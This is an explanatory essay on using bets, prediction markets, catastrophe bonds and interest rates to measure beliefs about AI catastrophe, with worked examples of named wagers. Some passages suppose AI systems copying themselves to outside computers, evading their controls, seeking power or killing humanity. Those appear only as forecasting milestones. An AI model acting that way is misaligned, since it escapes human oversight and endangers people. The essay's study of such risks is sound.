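| Yearly discount rate | Caplan and Yudkowsky | Grilo and Colbourn |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 3% | 73% | 56% |
| 5% | 94% | 60% |
| 10% | Any chance | 71% |

A pessimist with a discount rate of 5% would accept the 2017 terms even if he thought doom was only 6% likely, and one with a rate of 10% would accept them even if he was certain that humanity would survive. An observer can learn more about a bettor's beliefs from the shorter bet because impatience has less time to affect the result.

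Even this information is lost if the pessimist can get a cheaper loan. If Colbourn could borrow all he wanted at 11%, he would have no financial reason to accept 21%, however likely he thought extinction was. A refusal to bet is therefore weak evidence that someone doubts his own forecast. Grilo advises pessimists to borrow from banks first, and to bet only when further loans would cost as much as the bet. A pessimist who accepts 21% in that position reveals something about his beliefs, but an observer would need to know his finances to be sure.

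A bet can differ from a loan if repayment depends on something besides survival. In the comments on the 2017 bet, a reader called entirelyuseless said he had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 in return for a promise of $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone created unaligned superintelligent AI and the world was not destroyed. An ordinary loan has no such condition, because a bank would want its money back whether or not anyone created superintelligence.

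At 5% a year, the $10 would grow to about $27 in 20 years, so over that period the bet makes sense for Yudkowsky if the chance of having to pay is below 2.7%. If he thought unaligned superintelligence had a 50% chance of arriving in that time, he would need to give the world less than about a 5% chance of surviving it. These terms are much more informative than a promise to repay double, but the $10 stake is small enough that he might have accepted for fun.

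### Locking up the repayment

An optimist wants proof that the pessimist will be able to repay him. Readers of Grilo's post discussed Yudkowsky's objection that providing this proof can defeat the purpose of the bet. Suppose a pessimist has €30,000 and receives another €10,000 from an optimist. If he locks away €20,000 to guarantee the repayment, he can spend only €20,000 before the catastrophe he expects, whereas he could have spent all €30,000 without the bet.

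Even if the pessimist earns interest on the money he sets aside to guarantee repayment, he must set aside more than he received. At 5% above inflation, about €16,700 would grow to the €20,000 repayment, but he received only €10,000. In the 2017 bet, a full guarantee would have required about $106 in exchange for $100. If both sides can earn the same return, the guarantee always costs more than the stake, because an optimist accepts only if the repayment exceeds what the stake would have grown to.

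The pessimist can avoid the problem by spending the stake now and repaying from later income, but then the optimist has only a promise of repayment. Alternatively, the pessimist can secure the debt with a house. The writer gwern pointed out in the comments on Jones's post that a homeowner with a mortgage can live in the house and spend the borrowed money before the apocalypse.

Colbourn answered that he gave humanity roughly even odds of surviving the next five years, so he planned to keep about half his money beyond then. Reserving part of that half for the bet didn't change his spending much. He also expected his investments, which included start-ups and cryptocurrency, to more than double by 2028 if people survived. And he thought PauseAI could do far more good with €10,000 in 2024 than with €20,000 in 2028.

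Limited access to credit and the risk to his cryptocurrency partly explain why Colbourn chose the bet over a loan. He said that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income. He could borrow against his coins at about 10% a year, but the rate might rise above 15%, and he could lose the coins he had pledged. Even at 15%, though, a loan of €10,000 would have grown to only about €16,700 by the repayment date.

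Publicity explains much of the rest. Colbourn said that his major motivation was signalling and that he wanted to back his words with money. He would have preferred to bet against someone who campaigns for faster AI development, and had offered to bet up to $250,000. The long discussion under Grilo's post suggests that Colbourn got some of the attention he wanted. One commenter objected that people who lose money on bets in return for publicity make it harder to learn what bettors believe. The objection is fair, because an observer can't tell how much of the 21% Colbourn was paying for attention.

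### Whether the pessimist will pay

Counterparty risk is the chance that the other side of a bet won't pay. Jones thought it was a bigger obstacle than the apocalypse. He suggested that a pessimist who received $1 today should promise about $2 in 12 years if he could offer security, and perhaps $4 if he couldn't. If the optimist finds those two promises equally attractive, he must think an unsecured debt is only about half as likely to be paid as a secured one. The lack of security raises the annual interest rate from about 6% to 12%, before adjusting for inflation.

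At a 5% return, Caplan breaks even on the 2017 bet only if the chance of non-payment is below 6% over 13 years. One reader of his announcement thought the main question was whether both men, or their estates, would remember the bet and bother to settle it. No sensible person would sue over $200, so the bet relies on their reputations instead of legal enforcement.

Larger stakes create a more serious problem, because a pessimist's belief in doom can leave him unable to repay. Someone who expects the world to end by 2028 has a reason to spend everything before then. Another reader of the 2017 announcement predicted that Caplan would revise his view of Yudkowsky's creditworthiness as the danger from AI became clearer. An alarming year could also persuade a pessimist to spend his remaining money on preventing the catastrophe instead of repaying a bet. Grilo considered this possibility and judged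 that the world would look about as risky at the end of 2027 as it did in 2024, so Colbourn would pay.

Colbourn had trouble arranging collateral. A commenter offered to bet up to $10,000 if he pledged a building or another asset that was hard to sell quickly. But Colbourn had heard that a private contract with his house as collateral would probably not be enforceable. A mortgage might be, but it has to follow the rules for lending against property, which can include limits on interest. An escrow agent, who holds money for both sides until the bet settles, has to be trustworthy, and Yudkowsky's objection about locked funds applies here too. Automatic contracts backed by cryptocurrency need collateral worth far more than the debt, because the coins can collapse in value.

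### The gift deed

A deed is another way to make the promise binding. In English law and the systems that descend from it, a promise to give money is normally unenforceable if the other person provides nothing in return, but a properly signed deed can bind the giver anyway. The forum user bruce published a model deed in *Legal template for conditional gift deed* (2025) after making such an arrangement with Colbourn. The user gave $5,000 to PauseAI US, a charity Colbourn chose. Separately, Colbourn promised $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, both adjusted for inflation, to the user or a charity the user picks. He owes each payment only if more than a billion biological humans are alive on the date it is due.

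Colbourn repays 1.5 times the original sum instead of double. But he repays part of it sooner, so the arrangement costs him about 21% a year, nearly the same as his bet with Grilo. At a 5% return, the donor breaks even if each payment has about a 74% chance of arriving. The world's population was far above a billion in July 2026, which met the condition for the first payment.

Splitting the debt gives the donor an early test of Colbourn's reliability and leaves less money at risk afterwards. Because the deed sets a threshold of a billion people, Colbourn would owe nothing under it if a catastrophe left 500 million alive. He would still owe Caplan, and he would owe Grilo if Grilo or any of his heirs survived. The user does not claim that the template guarantees enforcement, and nobody appears to have tested it in court.

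### A checklist of terms

Two people who want to make a prepaid bet should settle the following points before any money changes hands:

- Choose the exact date and the number of biological humans who must be alive for the debt to stand. State whether survivors under the rule of a hostile AI count.
- Name a judge for unclear cases, and agree that if life appears to continue, the world has not ended.
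- Pick a price index, its first and last months, and a replacement in case the government stops publishing it. The index should match the currency, which it doesn't in Grilo's bet, where American prices adjust a debt in euros.
- Convert the repayment into a yearly rate above inflation, and compare it with the pessimist's cheapest loan and the optimist's best investment.
- Write down whether the repayment will come from income, property or a reserve. If it is a reserve, check that the pessimist still has more to spend with the bet than without it.
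- Decide what each side's heirs owe or receive, and what happens if the pessimist misses an instalment or goes bankrupt.
- If a charity will receive the repayment, name it and a substitute. Grilo prefers a direct transfer because he would otherwise lose 10% to tax.
- Ask a lawyer where the pessimist lives whether the courts would treat the agreement as a loan, a gift or a gambling debt.
- Have both sides record their probability of survival and their reasons for accepting, including any publicity they hope for, since nobody will be able to work these out from the terms.

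## Betting on earlier events such as milestones, policy decisions and near misses

A prepaid bet lets two people wager on extinction, but the optimist has to trust the pessimist to repay a long debt, and the pessimist may see little reason to save. They can avoid that debt by betting on a milestone, an event that people can check while money still has value and that is evidence about a later outcome. For example, they could bet on whether AI passes a difficult test, puts millions of people out of work or causes a smaller disaster, and the winner would collect as in an ordinary bet. The hard part is working out what the result implies about catastrophe, because people can agree on the chance of a milestone and still disagree about what it implies.

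### Choosing the event

A bet on a substitute event has to settle while winners can still use their money, and outsiders have to be able to check whether the event happened. The event also has to be much more likely on the path to one outcome than the other. If it is equally likely on both, the bet doesn't measure beliefs about which outcome will occur.

Suppose Nadia gives an AI catastrophe a 20% chance. Her milestone is that researchers catch an AI system copying itself to outside computers before 2030. She gives this a 60% chance if a catastrophe is coming and 20% if it isn't. Out of 100 futures, she expects:

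| | Milestone happens | Milestone doesn't happen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe later | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| No catastrophe | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Total | 28 | 72 | 100 |

A YES contract on the milestone is worth 28 cents to her. If the milestone happens, 12 of the 28 remaining futures end in catastrophe, so her risk estimate rises to 43%. If it doesn't, 8 of the 72 remaining futures end in catastrophe, so her estimate falls to 11%.

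The date of payment matters here, as it does with Ana's AGI contract. If this contract paid so late that any catastrophe would already have happened, YES would be worth 16/80, or 20 cents, to Nadia. Prompt payment doesn't help much if she would put her winnings into a pension, because a catastrophe would make the pension useless.

An observer who wants to recover Nadia's risk estimate from the price needs both of her likelihoods. Let r be the risk of catastrophe, a the chance of the milestone if a catastrophe is coming, and b its chance if not. Then

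price = r × a + (1 − r) × b, so r = (price − b) / (a − b)

With her numbers, r is (0.28 − 0.20) / (0.60 − 0.20), or 20%. Suppose Omar also values the contract at 28 cents, but gives the milestone a 50% chance if a catastrophe is coming and 25% if it isn't. His risk estimate is then (0.28 − 0.25) / (0.50 − 0.25), or 12%. A YES result would raise it to 21%, and a NO result would lower it to 8%.

Nadia and Omar would have no reason to trade with each other, even though she thinks catastrophe is much more likely than he does. Small pricing errors also distort the implied risk more when a and b are close together. If thin trading makes the price one cent too high, the implied risk is off by 2.5 percentage points with Nadia's likelihoods and 4 points with Omar's.

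### The Barnett and Besiroglu bet

In 2022, the AI researchers Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet up to $1,000 against a forum post claiming that AI might become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, listed seven milestones:

- AI scores above 80% on every task in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects.
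- It scores above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator.
- It solves more than 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming test, on the first try.
- It wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.
- A laboratory trains a single model using more than 10³⁰ calculations, or hardware that would cost $1 billion to rent.
- A robot washes dishes, unloads a dishwasher and stacks the dishes reliably, at close to human speed.
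- Tesla's self-driving cars make fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

Barnett and Besiroglu would win if at most one of these happened by the deadline. They offered even odds if the deadline was the start of 2026. If it was the start of 2030, their opponents had to risk three dollars to win one.

One opponent accepted the 2030 version, risking $1,500 to win $500, so he needed a 75% chance that at least two milestones would happen to break even. Other readers found these terms odd, because the forum post had claimed only a greater than 30% chance of extreme danger. Barnett answered that the milestones fell far short of AGI, so someone who took the post seriously should think them much more likely than 30%. Another reader complained that even if he won, the opponent would have locked up his money for eight years to earn 33%, about 3.7% a year. Barnett and Besiroglu had tried to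 reduce this problem by offering a series of two-year contracts instead.

Barnett conceded in March 2023, nearly three years before the earlier deadline. He didn't think he had lost yet, but he expected to. Besiroglu conceded in December 2023, and both men paid.

The bet exposed a mistake about AI progress, but one that was partly about the tests. Barnett later noted that random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, and that even 80% wouldn't show great competence. When AI suddenly improved on MATH, he cut his estimated chance of winning the 2026 version of the bet to about 50%. But his median date for AGI moved by only a few years, because he had looked at the problems and found them easier than he expected.

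Easy tests are informative mainly when AI fails them. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance of AGI within ten years. They give AI a 95% chance of passing a certain test soon if AGI is that close, and a 70% chance if it isn't. A pass raises their estimate only to 58%, while a failure lowers it to 14%. To learn more from a pass, people need a test that AI would be unlikely to pass if AGI were far away.

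### A harder test, and the dispute that remained

FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, looked like such a test. The outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that the best AI score was about 5% when the tier opened in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, then solved the last problem no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between the best systems.

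AI solved every problem on the mathematics test, but this settled none of the bets on extinction and might hardly have changed a reasonable person's estimate of the risk. Suppose someone put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, and the probability that AI would master the problems by late 2026 at 95% if a catastrophe was coming and 90% if it wasn't. The result would raise their estimate of the risk to 21%. If they had instead chosen 30% and 15%, their estimate would rise to 33%. They can't determine from the scores which pair of probabilities is right. People who dispute the danger often disagree about whether developers will be able to control a system this capable, and the test doesn't measure control.

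The contest also shows that a milestone can change before a bet on it settles. The 5% refers to the original set of 50 problems, and the 97.6% to a corrected set of 43 that Epoch AI published in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A bet made in 2025 on a score of 90% would have needed a rule for replacing faulty problems.

### Bets on the economy

Economic milestones are closer to what people fear or hope for, and governments publish the figures. The table covers three current bets on these milestones. For each bet, it shows how likely a large change must be for the side betting on it to break even on average, assuming a dollar is worth the same to that side whatever happens.

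| Bet | That side risks | To win | Break-even chance | Standing in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manheim against Grilo, on US unemployment | $1,000 | $2,000 | 33% | Open; pays in January 2028 |
| MacAskill against Moll, on US growth | $10,000 | $40,000 | 20% | Open until early 2034 |
| Karnofsky against Caplan, on world output | $1,000 | $5,000 | 17% | Open until the end of 2044 |

David Manheim, a superforecaster, bet Vasco Grilo that US unemployment would average above 8% in 2027. If Manheim loses, he donates $1,000 to an organisation that Grilo chooses. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* records the exchange that led to the bet. Grilo's median forecast for the 2027 rate was about 4%, and Manheim's was above 6%. An average of 7% would fit Manheim's forecast better than Grilo's, but Manheim would still lose.

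High unemployment would also be poor evidence about AI. In the comments on *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$ that the unemployment rate* (Grilo, 2025), Manheim explained that his forecast came partly from short AI timelines and partly from pessimism about American economic policy. He could win if AI companies did well and replaced workers, or if they did badly and the stock market crashed, causing a recession. A pandemic can also raise unemployment, as in 2020, when the US rate reached almost 15%. By July 2026 AI had caused no material rise in the rate, according to an essay by Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, described in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

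Manheim added that the bet was a useful hedge because the money would be worth more to him if he was right. If a dollar is worth 1.5 times as much to him when unemployment is high, he breaks even at a 25% chance of winning instead of 33%. So even when a milestone bet avoids the problem of extinction, its terms can differ from the bettor's beliefs. Manheim also considered the terms close to fair and mainly wanted a public record of his views. Another commenter, Dan Keys, thought such bets teach observers less than bets where each side expects a clear profit.

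In August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill and the economist Benjamin Moll made a bet with each other about explosive economic growth, and three other people made similar bets. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. MacAskill wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US output per person after inflation is at least 15% above its previous peak, which must be at least a year old.

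Comparing output with its previous peak excludes recoveries from recessions. If output fell from 100 to 85 and returned to 100 a year later, yearly growth would be almost 18%, but output would be no higher than its old peak. Another clause counts only humans in the population, in case official statistics someday include AI systems. The losers pay as soon as the government publishes a qualifying figure. The bet has no escrow and relies on the parties' reputations.

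If MacAskill wins, Moll will give the $40,000 to a charity of MacAskill's choice that works on AI safety or similar risks. The money would arrive when AI was already transforming the economy and safety work might be urgent. If a dollar in that future is worth three times as much to MacAskill as a dollar without explosive growth, he breaks even with only a 7.7% chance of winning, because 0.077 × 3 × $40,000 roughly equals 0.923 × $10,000. The other two people betting on fast growth would receive cash. If growth made them so rich that a dollar was worth half as much to them, they would need a 33% chance of winning to break even at the same four-to-one odds.

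Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, expects AI to change the economy dramatically but hasn't decided whether the change will be good or bad. So in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan agreed to pay him $5,000 if, in any year up to 2044, inflation-adjusted world output is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Quadrupling in 20 years requires growth of about 7.2% a year. By Karnofsky's reading of the data, his side of the bet would have lost in every earlier 20-year period.

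A win for Karnofsky would show that something extraordinary had happened, but the combined bet can't show how likely he thinks the bad version is, as separate bets on feast and famine could. The terms also count production by AI systems that serve no human purpose, even in outer space, so a hostile AI could quadruple output after killing everyone, and Karnofsky would win the bet but never collect. If a bettor dies, the terms cancel the payment and a backup judge names the winner.

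Caplan is the main judge in his own bet and has to decide whether it is "plausible" that output crossed either threshold. He has promised to look beyond official statistics, which might miss some AI production. Karnofsky gets a measure closer to what he cares about, but he has to trust Caplan to apply it fairly.

### Searching for informative questions

The bets above began with disagreements between particular people. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to find good milestones systematically in *Conditional Trees*, a paper for the Forecasting Research Institute. A conditional tree is a diagram of events, showing each event's probability and its effect on the probability of a final outcome. The final outcome they used was AI causing the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100.

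The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Every interviewee estimated the risk of extinction, named events that would change the estimate substantially, and said by how much. The researchers then turned these events into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and their answers helped select 13 for closer study. The superforecasters later spent about 20 minutes on each of the 13, while 11 experts answered smaller random selections.

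McCaslin and colleagues scored each question by the share of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction that its answer would remove on average. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, uncertainty can be measured as

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 0 when the outcome is certain and 1 when p is 50%. At Nadia's 20%, it is 0.72. After her milestone settles, it will be 0.99 if the answer is yes (a 28% chance) and 0.50 if no (72%), which averages 0.64. The milestone therefore removes about 12% of her uncertainty on average. Omar's likelihoods are closer together, so the same milestone removes only about 4% of his.

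The researchers compared their questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on Metaculus and Manifold. The superforecasters' answers gave these scores, among others:

| Event | Origin | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes many deaths and the response is ineffectual | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems shut many people out of voting, travel, housing or their own money by 2030 | Interviews | 3.55% |
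| Developers have to disable a power-seeking AI, at a cost above $5 million, by 2050 | Interviews | 1.59% |
| Researchers succeed at aligning superintelligent AI | Forecasting sites | 0.28% |
| Governments restrict computing power | Forecasting sites | 0.13% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions settling by 2030, the interview questions removed nine times as much uncertainty on average as the popular ones, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.025). Among questions settling later, they removed eleven times as much, but there were so few questions that this difference could have been due to chance.

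Even the best question removes only a little over 6% of the uncertainty. Events that would greatly change a forecast are usually ones the forecaster thinks unlikely. An event with a 10% chance of happening can raise the risk of extinction at most tenfold, because the probability of both the event and extinction can't exceed the total probability of extinction. The interviewers asked for events with at least a 10% chance, partly so that people would have a reasonable chance of seeing them happen.

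The scores come from very few people, so one enthusiastic rating could raise a question's average a lot. For every question, at least one person expected to learn almost nothing from the answer. The quick selection round was also unreliable. As a check, the researchers included a question drawn at random from the bottom half of the list, about AI systems making purchases on their own. The experts rated it the second most informative of the questions settling by 2030.

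Two groups can still disagree widely about the risk of extinction after an informative event. On average, the superforecasters put the risk at 0.25% and said that the event in the 2030 question, AI shutting people out of ordinary life, would multiply it by 13.4. The experts' average risk was 16.8%, and their average multiplier was 1.9. Multiplying these averages is only a rough guide, but it takes the superforecasters to about 3% and the experts to about 32%. The ratio between the two estimates would shrink, but the gap would grow from about 17 percentage points to almost 29.

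All of these figures are predictions about how people will change their minds. McCaslin and colleagues propose checking them after the first questions settle in 2030. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) has opened the extinction question and four informative earlier ones to the public, along with paired questions on the risk of extinction if each earlier event does or doesn't happen. The answers can show which events would most change each forecaster's estimate. But *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* points out that people often disagree because they divide up the possibilities differently, so a list of events that suits one person's reasoning may not suit another's.

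### Betting on the policies that would help

A person who fears AI could also bet on policies that might prevent a catastrophe. She might buy YES on a federal moratorium on new data centres, a national AI safety law, or a US-China agreement on the most advanced AI. She would win money if the policy is adopted, when she is more likely to live long enough to use it, and lose money in futures she expects to be dangerous and perhaps short.

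In the earlier example, the forecaster gave a pause a 20% chance overall and a 27% chance given survival. If she plans to save her winnings until the danger has passed, YES is worth 27 cents to her. She could buy it at 24 cents from anyone who shares her 20% forecast but expects no catastrophe, and both would expect to gain.

Her advantage is a problem for anyone who uses the market to forecast policy. If many such traders push the price to 27 cents, a journalist who reads it as a 27% chance of a pause will overstate the traders' own estimate, which is 20%. Observers also can't tell how much of the price comes from the traders' fear of catastrophe unless they already know how likely the traders think a pause is.

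Someone who wants money for safety work might need to take the opposite side. Strong laws could leave little for donors to do, and with no laws at all the situation might be hopeless. Extra money would then be most useful after a partly adequate policy, or after a good one narrowly failed. Suppose a donor has these beliefs:

| Policy | Probability | Worth of a dollar to the donor |
|---|---|---|
| Strong law | 10% | 1 |
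| Weak law | 30% | 3 |
| No law | 60% | 1 |

The weighted total is 10 + 90 + 60, or 160. A contract that pays only for a strong law is worth 10/160 to her, or about 6 cents, so at 10 cents she should buy NO. A contract that pays for any law is worth 100/160, or about 63 cents, although she gives it a 40% chance. To choose a side of a policy contract, she has to decide in which outcome her money would do the most good, and that may be harder than forecasting the law. Even a selfish buyer can misjudge when money would be most useful to her, because a successful pause might lead to safe superintelligence and such abundance that she has little use for the winnings.

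Betting on a policy can also affect the policy. A $100 bet on a moratorium gives the buyer another reason to campaign for it and the seller a reason to campaign against it. It also ties up $100 that the buyer could have spent on campaigning. These effects matter little when the stakes are small, but with large stakes a lobbyist could profit from the vote he was trying to influence.

### Shelter tickets

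Fox's *Bets on an Extreme Future* describes a proposal by Robin Hanson in which people would trade tickets to shelters that could protect them from a disaster, instead of claims that pay money. A ticket is most useful in the futures where money may be useless, so someone who fears a disaster has a selfish reason to buy one.

A ticket's price still combines the buyer's estimate of the chance of a disaster, how much she thinks the shelter would help, and how much she values her survival. Suppose she thinks a disaster has a 1% chance and that the shelter would raise her chance of surviving it from 10% to 60%. If she values her survival at $2 million, the ticket is worth 0.01 × 0.5 × $2 million, or $10,000, to her. She would pay the same if she thought a disaster was twice as likely but the shelter half as useful. Ticket prices for two shelters of different quality would give observers more to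 compare, but observers would still need to know how useful each shelter was.

Fox also notes that tickets work only if the shelter protects against the disaster, the holder has time to reach it, and the people controlling entry still honour tickets. A slow nuclear winter might meet all three conditions. Shelters might not help against a hostile AI far more capable than humans, and in that case ticket prices wouldn't reflect the risk, however much people feared it.

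Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on existential risk, thinks the larger problem is how slowly such a market would correct mistakes. In *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses*, he notes that people who overestimate the risk of a disaster gradually lose money betting on it, while people who underestimate it lose nothing until the disaster happens, and perhaps not even then. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, there is about an 82% chance that it won't happen in the next 20 years. If it doesn't, traders who thought it impossible will have done better than traders who estimated the risk correctly.

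### Near misses

*Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* proposes a market in events that are frightening but survivable, and that happen often enough for traders to learn from them. Examples include a large meteor passing between the Earth and the Moon, a conventional war between nuclear powers, and accidents in nuclear plants or biology laboratories. Optimists and pessimists would both lose money regularly if they misjudged how often these events occur.

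Traders would learn about near misses much faster than about catastrophes. If each near miss has a chance k of becoming a catastrophe, the expected number of catastrophes is k times the number of near misses. Ten near misses a year imply a risk of about 0.1% a year if k is one in 10,000 and about 1% if k is one in 1,000. Traders could get very good at predicting the number of near misses without learning anything about k. Astronomers can estimate k for meteors from the size of the Earth and the paths of asteroids, but nobody has a comparable calculation for AI.

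An AI near miss can also change the later risk. A laboratory might discover that a system had evaded its controls, and then improve those controls. The discovery would be evidence that such systems are dangerous, but the improved controls would make the next system safer. A contract on near misses would have to specify who investigates, what counts as evading controls, and whether a company can affect the result by not reporting an incident.

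Large payouts for disasters might encourage someone to cause one. One reader of Fox's post predicted that wicked people would quickly do something horrible to win a bet. Another replied that terrorists could already buy oil futures, bet against oil companies and blow up a pipeline, but don't seem to fund themselves that way. Still, a small prediction market may be easier to exploit than the oil market if one person can both cause the event and buy most of the contracts.

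### Extending a curve from smaller disasters

Manifold user Scrooge McDuck has tried to estimate the risk of extreme disasters from smaller ones. *The curve of AI death* introduces a series of questions about AI disasters with different death tolls. Most people would survive most of them, so winners could enjoy their mana. In plagues, wars and financial crises, the size of disasters roughly follows a power law, which means that multiplying the size by a given number always divides the probability by the same factor:

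P(at least x deaths) = C × x^(−α)

Here C sets the overall level of risk and α sets how quickly the risk falls as the death toll rises. Suppose traders give an AI disaster with at least 10,000 deaths a 10% chance, and one with at least a million deaths a 3% chance. A hundredfold increase in deaths divides the probability by 3.3, so α is about 0.26. If the curve continues to 8 billion deaths, the chance that everyone dies is about 0.3%.

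The estimate is very sensitive to the prices. If the second price were 5% instead of 3%, the estimate would be about 1.3%, more than four times as high. A two-cent gap is common on thinly traded questions. The contradictory Manifold prices mentioned earlier would give a curve that rises with the number of deaths.

The more basic dispute is whether one curve covers both accidents and extinction. Some people expect AI to kill a few people in car crashes and other accidents, and then, once it is powerful enough, to kill everyone at once. Scrooge McDuck accepts that the real curve may be more uneven than an ordinary power law, but thinks the arguments for such a jump are too weak to justify departing far from the pattern of other disasters. But unlike a plague, an AI could aim to kill people, and it would then continue until it succeeded or somebody stopped it. If there is a separate 5% chance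 of that, it will barely affect the traders' evidence about smaller disasters, so the curve will miss it.

Counting deaths from AI is also difficult. A user asked whether a pandemic would count if a laboratory had used AI to design the virus. Scrooge McDuck hadn't decided. He would be less inclined to blame AI if a worker had made an obvious blunder or the laboratory had a poor safety record, and more inclined if AI had made the virus more infectious or deadly.

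Historical incident counts don't solve this. A study by the insurance economist Martin Eling found that reported AI incidents and lawsuits grew by 29.7% to 62.2% a year, depending on the database (summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*). Eling warns that the growth partly reflects wider use of AI and changes in reporting.

### Catastrophe bonds

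Insurers already pass the risk of large natural disasters to investors through catastrophe bonds. Investors put money into a separate fund and receive regular interest. If a specified earthquake or hurricane happens, the fund pays the insurer, and the investors lose some or all of their money. Otherwise they get it back when the bond ends. Because the money is in the fund from the start, the insurer doesn't have to worry about whether investors can pay.

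AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes similar bonds for AI disasters. AI companies would pay the coupons, and those with better safety ratings would pay less. The proposal assumes that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money a year. They would want that 2% back, plus four to six times as much for taking an uncertain risk, so the coupon would be 10% to 14%. If five companies each paid $10 million a year, that $50 million would support a fund of roughly $350 million to $500 million.

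A reader who took a 12% coupon as the yearly chance of disaster would therefore overestimate it by a factor of six under the proposal's own assumptions. Part of the extra payment compensates investors for losing money at a bad time. An AI disaster would probably bring down technology shares too, shrinking investors' other savings just as the bond failed. They could offset this by betting against those shares, but a dollar is unusually valuable to them after a survivable disaster, so the coupon exaggerates that risk.

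The risk of extinction doesn't affect a catastrophe bond's coupon if extinction is equally likely whether or not a smaller disaster happens first, because extinction would also make worthless the government bonds an investor might have bought instead. A market in catastrophe bonds would therefore provide information about survivable disasters but not about extinction.

No AI catastrophe bond of this kind appears to exist. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) explains that insurers and investors haven't agreed on a measurable event that would trigger payment. A trigger based on outages could miss large insured losses that an AI service causes while still online, or pay out when an outage causes only small ones. Waiting for a court to assign blame would be more accurate but could take years. AI Frontiers also considers paying once AI losses across the industry pass a certain total.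 This avoids deciding which company was responsible but weakens each company's reason to be careful.

Current bond deals involve risks other than harm caused by AI. Singh's *Why insurers are turning to hedge funds to cover AI data centre* describes plans for bonds providing up to $1 billion of cover for data centres. The bonds would mainly cover earthquakes, hurricanes and similar events, so forecasters could learn little from their prices about the risk of harm from AI. Mondaq's *Commingling Of Risks* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a lawyer who works on catastrophe bonds told the trade publication Artemis that issuers were combining familiar risks, such as property damage and cyberattacks, instead of introducing entirely new ones.

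The first bond is hard to price because investors normally estimate losses from past ones, and there is little historical data, which AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* calls the core challenge. The fully funded structure is also expensive. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) adds that bonds can't replace setting safety standards and auditing companies.

The original proposal suggests that if nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, the risk might be higher than companies or regulators assumed. Investors might equally refuse to buy them because they didn't understand the trigger, had no data, or already owned too many technology shares.

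### Betting on what people will think later

When an event would happen too late or be too strange to settle a bet, people can bet on how better-informed forecasters will judge it. Fox describes a suggestion to choose 20 younger people whose judgement the bettors respect and ask them in 2040 which kind of AGI is more likely to come first. The bet could then settle before AGI arrives. This approach assumes that the panel will know more by then and that its members won't all share the same mistaken view.

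Fox's bet with Hanson on the same subject settles only if computers running human-level AI come to control more computing power than human brains do. Hanson wins if most of that AI is based on copies of human brains, and Fox wins otherwise. The loser owes what $3,000 invested in a broad American share fund at the time of the bet is worth at settlement. Shares may hold their value through the transition better than dollars would, but the bet is void if its terms no longer make sense. A vote in 2040 would avoid that problem by settling the bet on opinion instead of the event.

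A bet can also depend on the opponent's own later forecast. Grilo thought a nuclear war would be extremely unlikely to kill everyone. In the discussion of the unemployment bet, Thomas Kwa offered to bet $2 against Grilo's $98 that Grilo would someday raise his estimate of extinction from nuclear war by a factor of 50. Kwa could win while both were alive, as soon as new evidence persuaded Grilo to raise his estimate that much.

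These odds follow from the rule that a consistent forecaster's later estimates should, on average, equal the present one. If Grilo's present estimate is one in a million and he expects his later estimates to average more than that, he should raise his estimate now. He can therefore have at most a 1-in-50 chance of ever reaching 50 in a million. A larger chance would pull the average above one in a million, even if his estimate fell to zero in every other case. At exactly 2%, Grilo would lose $98 in two of every 100 cases and win $2 in the other 98, so his losses and winnings would both total $196.

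Given his own beliefs, Grilo could not expect to lose money by accepting. Kwa would profit if Grilo's estimate was more than 50 times too low and evidence of this appeared gradually. Grilo proposed a bet on energy consumption instead. One weakness of Kwa's offer is that Grilo would decide when his own opinion had changed, and admitting it would cost him $98. He also might not have time to revise his estimate if a nuclear war began without warning.

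## Reading expectations from interest rates and share prices

Bets and surveys about AI record the beliefs of the few people who take part. Interest rates depend on how much almost everybody saves and borrows, so they could show what a much larger group expects. People who expect extinction or great wealth have less reason to save. If enough people saved less, governments and companies would have to pay more to borrow. In the standard theory, long-term rates are too low for such expectations to be widespread among investors. But the theory also predicts that good news about AI will raise rates, and they have tended to fall around the release of new AI models.

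### Why both expectations raise the rate

People who save spend less now to have more later. If humanity goes extinct first, a saver gets nothing back. If AI makes her ten times richer, she gets her money back with interest, but it adds little to her life. In either case she would do better to spend more now, and perhaps to borrow. When many people do this, there are fewer lenders and more borrowers, so the real interest rate rises until enough people are willing to lend.

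In the simplest model of saving, the result is

real rate ≈ impatience + yearly chance of extinction + γ × expected growth − ½ × γ² × variance of growth

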